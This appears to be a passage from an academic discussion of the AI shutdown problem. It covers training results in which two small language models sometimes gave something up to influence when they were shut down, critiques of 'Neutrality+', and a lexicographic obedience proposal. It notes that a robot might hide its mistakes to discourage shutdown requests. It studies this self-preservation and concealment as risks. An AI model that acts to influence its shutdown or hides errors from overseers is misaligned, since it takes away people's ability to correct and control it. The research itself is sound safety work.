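A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a test that differed from their training, the models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. Afterwards, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

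This test is closer to the real worry than the coin boards, and the training clearly helped. But an agent that satisfied Neutrality+ would never give something up just to change when it is shut down. If a model had a 30% chance of doing so on each of ten independent occasions, it would have about a 97% chance of doing so at least once. The experiments support the claim that this training can change how models choose between lengths, but they have not yet produced a model that reliably avoids interfering with its shutdown.

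### The cost in performance

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much for safety. In his example, pressing a button gives an agent time to collect both coins on a board, and an ordinary agent learns to press it. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, but still gets a perfect score for usefulness because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

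If the long run offers 4 coins and the short run 2, the neutral agent averages 3 coins, and if the long run offers 100, the agent averages 51. Thorstad is right that the number of coins lost this way has no upper limit, though with two lengths the agent always averages at least half of what the long run offers. With ten equally likely lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest run, it would average only about a tenth. The finding that neutral agents were more useful than ordinary ones doesn't rebut his objection, since it relies on the measure he criticises.

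He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each length of run and ignores its influence over the length.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because a measure that counted all coins would reward a firm preference for longer runs, the preference that gives agents a reason to resist shutdown. They also rely on Thornley's argument that agents following Neutrality+ can be useful in the ordinary sense. People can still give such an agent more time, and it will use that time well.

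But Neutrality+ has its own drawbacks. Suppose a quick job is worth 3 whenever shutdown comes, while a thorough job is worth nothing if shutdown comes tonight and 5 if it comes tomorrow. If the agent weights both shutdown times equally, the quick job totals 6 and the thorough job 5, so it chooses the quick job. It does so even if shutdown is 99% likely to come tomorrow, when the thorough job would be worth 4.95 on average. Its designers could give tomorrow more weight in advance, but the agent would not adjust the weight when circumstances changed. And if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the agent has no reason to spend time recharging merely to keep itself running.

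Thorstad also doubts that we need to accept this drawback. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. But a request to shut down suggests that people have noticed something dangerous, which would give an agent that cares about human welfare or human wishes a reason to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

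That is a good reason to expect well-meaning agents to comply. But Thornley's proposal is meant to protect against agents whose training has given them the wrong goals, and such an agent may understand the request without caring about it. Thorstad can fairly ask for more evidence that such agents are likely. Still, someone who sees even a small chance of catastrophe could reasonably accept some loss of performance to avoid it, particularly in tasks where people rather than the agent decide how long it runs.

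### Strict priority for the shutdown instruction

Benavoli and colleagues offer an alternative that does not require gaps in the agent's preferences. They begin with a robot whose preference about the shutdown instruction is independent of its preferences about the task, so its utility is the sum of a part for each. If obeying is worth 100, a task worth 101 will make it disobey.

They change this in two ways. Whether shutdown is desirable now depends on what the person says, so the robot should stop if she says "shut down" and stay on if she says not to. Obedience also gets strict priority, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading the instruction. The resulting ranking is lexicographic, and it can be complete but violates the continuity axiom. They suggest the same structure could put a developer's standing instructions above a user's requests.

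The robot avoids the loss that Thorstad describes because it can still prefer a longer run when nobody has told it to stop. But that preference could also give it a reason to discourage people from telling it to stop, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. This problem doesn't arise in the assistance game, where the person sends her message before the robot acts, but it could easily arise in an office.

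Strict priority also causes problems when there are small risks. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a shutdown instruction while working and no chance of missing it while idle. If the robot compares the chances of obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, it will never do any work. Its designers could tell it to ignore tiny risks, but the priority would then no longer be strict.

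Benavoli and colleagues concede that a robot would struggle to learn this kind of preference from data. If someone always puts obedience ahead of tasks worth up to a million, the robot could conclude either that obedience has strict priority or that it is worth two million. Both conclusions fit all her choices, but a robot that drew the second would disobey to complete a task worth three million.
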